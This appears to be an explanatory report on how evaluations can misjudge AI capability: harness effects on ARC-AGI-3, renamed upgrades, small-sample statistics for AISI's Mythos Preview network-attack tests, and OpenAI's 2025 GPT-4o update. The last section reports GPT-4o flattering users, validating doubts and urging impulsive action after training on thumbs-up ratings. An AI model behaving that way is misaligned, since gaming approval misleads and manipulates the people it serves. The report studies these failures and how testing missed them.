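| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | WebGPT, fine-tuned to use a browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
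| Choosing between solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data for fine-tuning | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey were worth more than a factor of 5, and many were worth more than 20. The largest figure was for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuning was worth a factor of over 3,900 at following instructions but nothing on many other language tests. A model trained only to continue text presumably improves very slowly at following instructions as it grows, which would make *s* small and *g* very large.

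Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. The survey cites an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000, which a university department could afford. These figures leave out staff time, which may cost more than the compute. Some enhancements that need no training also make every answer far more expensive, which is a serious obstacle for a product with millions of users but hardly matters to someone who wants one dangerous answer. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which a developer strengthens its safeguards before a model reaches a level of capability known to be hazardous.

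More training tends to improve a model at most things, while a calculator mainly improves its arithmetic, so a model with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 is not equivalent overall to one trained with five times the compute. The gain can also vary with the model's size. Step-by-step prompting, for instance, usually helps larger models more. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any individual figure but consider the figures informative together.

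The gains also don't necessarily multiply. Two tools that each give a gain of a factor of 5 would give a factor of 25 together if they helped in unrelated ways, but a browser and a searchable library may supply many of the same missing facts, in which case the second adds little. In one example from the survey, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of about 5 on science and engineering tests and over 67 on mathematics tests. When the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the combined gain was over 6 on two of the science and engineering tests and over 2,000 on two of the mathematics tests. Most of these figures are minimums, so the exact ratios mean little, but the second enhancement evidently helped much more in mathematics.

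In March 2024, Eli Lifland, Joel Becker and Simeon Campos tried to extend this work into a forecast in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI models. Like METR, they wanted risk assessments to allow for improvements that come after testing. They used the earlier survey to estimate how quickly the compute-equivalent gain rises over time, and called their estimates very rough. Many inputs were guesses, and they had to assume an "average task" that they couldn't define well.

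The survey's main conclusion was that the existing data couldn't support a good forecast. It called for experiments on how well enhancements combine, and for direct tests of dangerous abilities instead of converting improvements into compute. That seems right. The survey's figures are evidence that cheap enhancements can produce large gains, but they are little help in predicting how large next year's will be.

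### What GPT-6 Astra could remember between moves

In 2026, ARC Prize and OpenAI directly compared one model in different harnesses. They tested memory rather than a browser or calculator, and measured its effect in points on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark ARC Prize had launched in March.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. To set a baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. A system's score depends on how far it gets and how few actions it needs relative to that baseline, so a score of 62.7% does not mean it solved 62.7% of the games. People can solve every game, but many do so slowly or give up. On the games ARC Prize has made public, OpenAI estimates that the average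 human tester scored 48%.

The argument about memory began with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before it acts, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest parts, including the model's early moves.

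OpenAI replaced the harness with one that kept the private reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long, instead of cutting it off. The company calls these features retained reasoning and compaction, and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Opus 5 was tested in a different harness, the official one, and on different games, which ARC Prize keeps private.

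ARC Prize then adopted both approaches. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the day Astra launched, reports results from two harnesses:

- The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model decides what to write in its visible notes, and can carry those notes through the game.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction.

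ARC Prize ran Astra in each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, or thinking budget. All twelve runs used the non-public games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost, to the nearest $1,000 | Provider Adapter cost, to the nearest $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
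| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different rows of the table. Each is the best of six runs, and the 99.9% came from the high effort setting rather than the maximum. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points instead of 37.2. ARC Prize's policy is to use single runs rather than averages, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may well be due to chance.

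The score depends heavily on reasoning effort in the Standard harness but only slightly in the Provider Adapter harness. Astra with no reasoning effort and good memory scored 34 points more than Astra with maximum effort and only its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness was also cheaper in every row, because the model didn't have to repeat work it had already done. By contrast, several enhancements in the 2023 survey multiplied the cost of use by ten or more.

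In the Standard harness, Astra scored half as high at the low reasoning setting as it did with no reasoning, which is puzzling. With private reasoning turned off, Astra may have done more of its reasoning in visible notes, which the harness kept, but a single run at each setting isn't enough to tell.

### Why ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score

ARC Prize says it uses its Standard harness because every model gets the same interface, which makes scores from different companies comparable. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness, deciding for itself what to write down. Astra did this rather well, inventing a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and using it to record rules and plan several moves ahead.

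ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of elaborate harnesses. In its test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game, as The Decoder reported when the benchmark launched. The harness's builders had evidently done much of the thinking. Nvidia has since built a harness in which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

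This objection does not apply to the Provider Adapter harness, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of the games. In July, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet told critics that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" were off limits but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable, The Decoder reported. Chollet admitted that letting each company use its own settings created "a potential parity issue", which he was willing to accept if testers reported the settings and costs clearly.

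The Standard harness also has a parity problem. Every model gets the same interface, but models trained to rely on retained reasoning lose more when a harness removes it. Later results suggest that the size of the loss varies considerably. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the competition's end-of-year results, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon 97.5% with a provider adapter and 49.8% in the Standard harness, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 100% and 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness with 81.2%. The ranking of the models therefore depends on the harness, and "like-for-like" describes the test conditions better than their effect on each model.

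### Which number is Astra's capability

Astra's 62.7% is the right score for measuring progress since GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's 7.8% also came from ARC Prize's official harness. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage did so without mentioning the change of harness. Comparing the two official-harness scores still shows an improvement of 55 percentage points in two months, but not how much of it OpenAI could have achieved by giving Sol better memory.

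The higher score better reflects what Astra can do in practice. Most customers use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT or Codex, which keep the model's reasoning between steps, and any programmer using OpenAI's API can turn on the same features. The higher score is also the fairer comparison with humans, because ARC Prize's human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, although they had no notepad.

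The Provider Adapter score is also the better guide to Astra's capability, as distinct from its behaviour. Astra's weights are the same in both harnesses, so if they can produce a near-perfect score with general-purpose memory, 62.7% is a lower bound on what the model can do. A safety evaluator who stopped at that score would have underestimated the model. Even 99.9% may not be the limit of what it can learn to do in such games, since the benchmark has almost no room above that score.

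The Next Web's title overstates the harness's role by crediting it alone. With the same kind of memory, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3%, though OpenAI ran those tests itself and used the public games. Astra reached 62.7% without those memory features. Neither the better model nor the better memory comes near 99.9% alone, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Stating the gap as a compute-equivalent gain would be just as hard, because OpenAI would have to train versions of Astra with different amounts of compute and test them all in the Standard harness.

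ARC Prize also tested a setup called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run its own code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter. The Provider Adapter results could also be described as combined performance, with memory as the tool.

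Neither score establishes whether Astra is AGI, though OpenAI suggested at launch that it was. ARC Prize explicitly declined to call it AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real work lacks.

### Later revisions

ARC Prize has not revised the 62.7%, although Chollet gave the figure as 66% in a post at the time. The higher score varies by source. According to The Next Web, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, and the published announcement gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's *Results* listed 99.95% in late November. These differences are too small to matter for judging Astra, but they can make the score hard to trace to its source.

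ARC Prize promised to publish both scores from then on, with clear labels, but its *Results* table has only one column for ARC-AGI-3 and none for the harness. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, so a reader who compares scores down the column will make the same mistake as the early news reports. The budget also differed, because all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows for each run on the non-public games.

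OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, about eleven weeks after GPT-6. In the *Results* table, the score rose from 99.95% to 100%, which looks like no progress. In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%, if Faisal reports the later figure correctly. Part of that gain may be luck, since each score comes from a single run, but only the harder test conditions left enough room to show an improvement from a decimal release.

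## Upgrades that kept the old name: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Deep Think and Claude Mythos Preview

GPT-6.2 got a new version number, but some upgrades keep the old name. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a better model of the same name. Google did much the same with Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, and that spring testers published results for two different versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The gains from the first two upgrades were too large to be due to chance. The best-known result for Mythos Preview is a count of successes in ten attempts, which is much harder to interpret.

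### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and October 2024

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. Four months later, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced an "upgraded" version at the same price and speed, with its largest gains in programming. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects, using tests the model hasn't seen to check each fix. The June version solved 33.4% of the problems and the October version solved 49.0%.

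Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model before the 3.5 series, had solved 22.2%. The June release improved on that by 11.2 points and got a new version number, which didn't change when the October release added another 15.6 points.

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the safety and performance document for the upgrade, gives both versions' results side by side:

| Test | June version | October version |
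|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| Anthropic's own programming test | 64% | 78% |
| Simulated airline customer service | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| MMLU, with worked examples and reasoning | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| Questions about scanned documents | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Toxic requests refused | 96.4% | 89.2% |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | 11.0% | 5.3% |

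The gains are largest on tasks that require many steps. The MMLU score barely changed, so a tester who checked only that benchmark would have seen almost no improvement. The upgraded model also refused fewer requests of both kinds.

People who chatted with both versions noticed less improvement than might be expected from the programming scores. Anthropic's raters preferred the October version 61% of the time for work with documents but only 52% of the time for coding. Models do better on SWE-bench if they can navigate a large project and correct their own mistakes, but they may have little chance to do either in a short chat.

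METR's estimate of the time horizon also rose, from 18.7 minutes for the June version to about 28 minutes for the October version. The June figure comes from *AI Doubling Rate*, which reproduces METR's original data. The increase of about 50% in four months almost exactly matches METR's long-run trend of one doubling every seven months.

But a 50% difference in time horizon is weak evidence by itself. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimates error bars of roughly a factor of two in each direction. They are somewhat narrower for comparisons between models, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

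Measured horizons can also change when the model stays the same. That month METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and new testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, which is slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained from its upgrade. In a separate comparison using only the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software. Much of that increase is probably due to chance, since METR found statistically significant differences between the two programs only for GPT-4o and o3. The SWE-bench result is therefore much better evidence than the horizon gain that the October version was more capable.

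### What to call the second one

Anthropic's tables call the upgrade "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)", which left people to invent a name for the earlier model, and some added "(Old)". Many called the new model Claude 3.6, though that was never its official name. Within a week, gerrywastaken (2024) had published *Claude 3.6 renamer*, a small browser program that changed the name on screen. Anthropic named its next version, released in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it skipped 3.6 because users had already taken that name.

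Soon after the upgrade, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), "I agree we should have had a better name." He argued that ordinary software numbering doesn't suit models, which differ in size, speed and cost as well as quality, and take different lengths of time to train. A company may also find that it can quickly pre-train a better model with the same "size and shape" as the old one, which then fills the same place in the product range.

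In the 2023 argument over GPT-4, Narayanan and Kapoor assumed that routine updates involve fine-tuning but not expensive pre-training. Amodei, however, credited both pre-training and post-training when he was asked what had made Claude 3.5 Sonnet better at programming. He was speaking about the two versions together, so it isn't certain how much new pre-training went into the October one. But users can't infer from an unchanged name that the developer has only fine-tuned the model.

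Amodei also said that Anthropic had never changed a model's weights without telling anyone, except in a trial that ran for a day or two before the October announcement. Anthropic served the new version to a fraction of users, and some of them said that Claude had got a lot better.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think in November 2025 and February 2026

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini spends much longer on a question and explores several possible solutions in parallel. When Google introduced Gemini 3 Deep Think in November 2025, its verified score on ARC-AGI-2 was 45.1%. This benchmark is the predecessor of the interactive games on which ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, but its puzzles are static. Each presents a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

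On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think under the same name, and ARC Prize verified a score of 84.6%. On the 120-puzzle test set, the gain is equivalent to solving about 47 more puzzles, too many to plausibly be luck. The score doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better underlying model and how much from better use of the extra thinking time.

The underlying model had evidently improved, because Google released it separately about a week later as Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. Google changed the version number on only one of the two products, although their improvements were closely related.

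Google's safety documents followed its version numbers. Google publishes a model card for most releases, which is meant to cover known limitations, safeguards and safety performance. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the company may update a card when it improves or revises a model, so Google could document an upgrade that keeps its name. It doesn't seem to have done so for the Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists entries roughly by date, with nothing between the card for Gemini 3 Flash, dated 17 December 2025, and the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, dated 19 February 2026. Google had last updated the Gemini 3 Pro card in November. The previous generation's Deep Think does have its own card.

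The upgraded Deep Think therefore appears to have been released a week before the nearest relevant card, which carries another product's name. During that week, anyone who looked up "Gemini 3 Deep Think" would have found evidence about the earlier version, which scored little more than half as well as the upgrade on ARC-AGI-2.

Google had faced criticism over a late model card before. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, in apparent violation of promises it had made to governments. A spokesperson replied that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including evaluations during development and "assurance evaluations" before release, and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published a card. The reply may well have been accurate, but without published results, outsiders had to take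 Google's word that the tests had happened and that the results were acceptable.

Anthropic handled Claude 3.5 Sonnet better in this respect. The addendum reports that the October version showed "stronger capabilities across all domains" that Anthropic tests for catastrophic risk, though not enough to require stricter safeguards. American and British government institutes tested the model before release, and METR assessed it separately. All this was done even though the upgrade had not triggered the full evaluation that Anthropic's policy required for larger advances.

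### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous, it limited access to selected partners, who were to use the model to secure important software as part of the Project Glasswing programme. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also received access.

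AISI's main test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. An AI agent starts with a foothold inside the network and finishes the test only if it completes every step.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reported that the model finished a simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had never finished Cooling Tower. AISI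 concluded that large jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases".

The two tests look comparable. Both consisted of ten attempts at the same simulation, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The budget matters because models were still improving on this test when they reached the limit. AISI doesn't describe any change to the harness for this simulation, though it doesn't explicitly rule one out.

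Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that AISI's April result for Claude Mythos Preview came from an internal checkpoint that predated the release, while its stronger May result came from the version the Glasswing partners had received on 7 April. Readers can easily mistake the April result for a test of the released model and the May result for a test of a later upgrade. Epoch AI's labels for the two versions, "Early" and "April", can add to the confusion, because AISI published its results for the "Early" version in April and for the "April" version in May. Until May, AISI's published result understated the capabilities of the model the partners were already using.

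The mix-up affected a public argument. Some commentators said Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI found that this was roughly true of the early version, and that several published comparisons had used that version.

Neither count predicts what would happen to a real company, because the simulated network has no defenders and few of the protections that companies often have, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

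### Whether six in ten is better than three in ten

The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3 of 10. Because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, ten attempts give only a rough idea of its underlying success rate. The usual 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7% to 65% with 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% with 6. These ranges overlap a great deal, so the results don't establish that the newer checkpoint is twice as reliable.

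Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare such small counts. The two checkpoints made 20 attempts between them and finished 9. If they are equally good, any difference between their results is luck, as if the 20 results had been written on cards, shuffled and dealt ten to each checkpoint. Fisher's test calculates how often luck would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one, in either direction.

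Luck alone would produce a difference at least this large about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37). Nine successes can't divide equally between two checkpoints, so the most even split is 5 to 4, followed by 6 to 3. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if luck would produce one as large less than 5% of the time. To reach that level against 3 successes, the newer checkpoint would have had to finish at least 9 of its 10 attempts.

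The 37% is calculated on the assumption that the two checkpoints are equally good, so it is not the probability that they are. A test this small could easily have missed a real improvement. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment with ten attempts per checkpoint would give a significant result only about one time in eight.

Other results suggest that the newer checkpoint is better. It finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, up from 0 of 10 for the earlier one. This difference isn't significant either (*p* ≈ 0.21), but it is in the same direction. Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index, built like its general one, and found the released version "much stronger" than the early checkpoint. It estimated that the released version was about seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This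 is good evidence of a substantial advance, though its size remains quite uncertain even with fifteen benchmarks.

### How many attempts an upgrade needs

A tester can decide in advance how many attempts to make, based on the success rates they want to tell apart and how often they will accept two kinds of error. The test may report a difference between equally good versions, and a 5% significance level limits these false alarms to about one in twenty such comparisons. It may also miss a real difference. A test with 80% *power* detects a difference of the chosen size four times in five.

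If the two versions succeed at true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p̄* is the average of the two, the number of attempts needed for each version is approximately

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.8416 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The number 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.8416 sets the power at 80%. The square roots measure how much results vary by luck. The denominator is the important part because it squares the difference between the rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed.

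| True success rates | Attempts needed for each version | Total tokens, at up to 100 million per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42 | 8.4 billion |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 | 313 billion |

AISI would therefore have needed about four times as many attempts to have a good chance of confirming a doubling from 30% to 60%. An upgrade that raised the success rate from 50% to 55% would be practically impossible to confirm this way. Five such upgrades in a row would take a model from 50% to 75%, but a tester who made ten attempts after each would probably not find a significant change at any single step.

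The same arithmetic explains why the Claude 3.5 Sonnet result is much more reliable. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and about 155 would have been enough to detect a rise from 33.4% to 49.0%. Scores on smaller sets of tasks can be misleading even within a careful evaluation. When Anthropic adjusted the prompt and let the upgraded Sonnet take up to 50 steps instead of 15 on a computer-use test, its overall score rose from 14.9% to 22%, but its score on operating system tasks fell from 54.2% to 41.7%. That was a drop from 13 successes to 10 out of 24 tasks, which chance alone could explain.

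Testers can get more information from each attempt by counting the steps an agent completes. An agent that fails at the last of 32 steps has done much better than one that fails at the second, but neither adds to a count of finished attacks. Epoch AI uses the average number of completed steps for its index.

Giving both versions the same large set of questions, as Kaplan recommends, also helps. Suppose an upgrade changes 10% of the answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 5 points. The tester can ignore the 85% of questions on which nothing changed, and needs about 470 questions instead of 1,565. The reduction would be smaller if the upgrade changed more answers in both directions.

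Adding questions to a test doesn't help if the model already answers them correctly. In AISI's separate set of shorter hacking tasks, Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

How precisely a tester needs to measure an upgrade depends on the decision that follows. The difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate matters a lot to a company that wants to know whether an agent will finish a job on its first try, but less to an attacker who can try again. With ten independent attempts, a system that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of finishing at least once, and one that succeeds 60% of the time has a chance of over 99.9%. Real defenders might notice the failures and cut the attempts short, which the simulation doesn't model. But for an evaluator who only wanted to know whether Mythos Preview could take over a weakly defended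 network at all, the first three successes in April were enough.

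## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what its tests missed

Good test results don't guarantee that an update is an improvement. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after most of its checks had gone well. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, is short and general. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, describes how the company trains and checks updates released under an existing model's name.

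### The sixth update to GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five general updates before April 2025: on 12 August, 3 September and 20 November 2024, and on 29 January and 27 March 2025. Some raised the model's capability as well as changing its style. In January, for instance, OpenAI moved the training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 and reported better scores in science and mathematics. The August note was much vaguer. In it, OpenAI said that people tended to prefer the new version, and admitted that it didn't yet know how to describe the differences in detail.

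OpenAI began releasing the sixth update to users on Thursday 24 April 2025, and all of them had it by Friday. In the release note, OpenAI mentioned better handling of memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to the way the model responded. Sam Altman said OpenAI had improved "both intelligence and personality" but conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering people), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

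Users noticed over the weekend. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* reported that Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI, was among those who raised the alarm. OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

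Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Each update to GPT-4o involved new post-training. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes several responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score combines reward signals such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

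OpenAI combined several changes in the April update, involving user feedback, memory and data freshness, among other things. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause a fault together. Suppose someone describes a bad business idea. The main signal gives a frank response 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank response scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering one scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Two changes that each raised the weight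 of users' ratings by 20 percentage points, starting from zero, would have this effect only in combination. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

A thumbs-up also reflects how people feel when they read a response, before they have acted on it. Someone may enjoy hearing that their cafe will succeed, then feel differently after paying the first month's rent. In its April account, OpenAI blamed the update's problems on too much attention to this kind of short-term feedback.

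Shear argued that the source of the reward matters more than the balance, because a model that games users' approval learns to manipulate people, while one that games a mathematics test may produce answers that are only technically correct. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes him at length. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, and took the May account to mean that OpenAI had done so for the first time. The April account makes this less clear, because it describes teaching models with such ratings as normal practice. OpenAI may have used the ratings in some other way before.

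The flattery was mainly a change in behaviour, since OpenAI could mitigate much of it overnight with new instructions, without restoring any lost ability. But each checkpoint combines behaviour and capability, so restoring an earlier one changes both. The rollback removed the worst of the flattery, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. Altman complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

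### What each check showed

OpenAI describes four kinds of check on a model before release.

*Offline evaluations* measure how a model responds to fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The April update generally did well on them, even on the tests of behaviour. OpenAI later concluded that the evaluations hadn't been "broad or deep enough" to catch sycophancy.

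OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Three employees told them that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team raised the problem outside the formal tests.

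*Safety evaluations* can block a release, so the April update presumably passed them, though OpenAI doesn't give the results. These evaluations focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A model that encourages an ordinary person's bad decision could easily pass. OpenAI also had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. It ran its tests for severe risks, and its organised attempts to make a model misbehave, only on possible frontier models and risky new features.

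In *A/B tests*, OpenAI gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, looking at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, and the rate of return had by then become an important measure inside the company.

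This last check was a poor safeguard against flattery because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If training had made the model's answers more pleasing but less honest, that would have looked like success in an A/B test based on approval. The result could still have been accurate. Most people may have liked the new version, at least for a few days, while those who complained in public hated it.

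Some testers felt uneasy about the update, but its measurements were good and OpenAI released it. The company later called this "the wrong call". Under its rules, a bad personality was not a reason to stop a release, and the testers had no number to weigh against the A/B results.

Nobody had measured the model's flattery because OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company had known about the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet part of the pre-release checks. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and some experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that they were astonished OpenAI didn't have one.

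### What OpenAI promised

In its two accounts OpenAI promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process and train models to avoid it;
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- let users choose between several default personalities;
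- announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Its later handling of changes to existing models is mixed:

| Change | How OpenAI announced it | Limitations or setbacks it reported |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, new snapshot, around the start of June 2025 | In the release notes only when it withdrew the snapshot on 6 June | A rise in automated content warnings |
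| GPT-5, warmer tone, 15 August 2025 | In a post on X, with no entry in the release notes | None in the post |
| GPT-5 Instant, better responses to distress, 3 October 2025 | In the release notes that day | Slightly more factual errors, reported 24 days later |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, less thinking time, 10 January 2026 | In an entry dated 4 February | An accidental cut to one setting, reported once fixed |
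| GPT-5.2 Instant, style, 10 February 2026 | In the release notes that day | None in the notes |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, tone, 16 March 2026 | In the release notes that day | None in the notes |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, style, 28 May 2026 | In the release notes that day | Loss of the "canvas" editing feature |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, new version for chat, 6 August 2026 | In an announcement and a system card that day | Worse results on a self-harm test |

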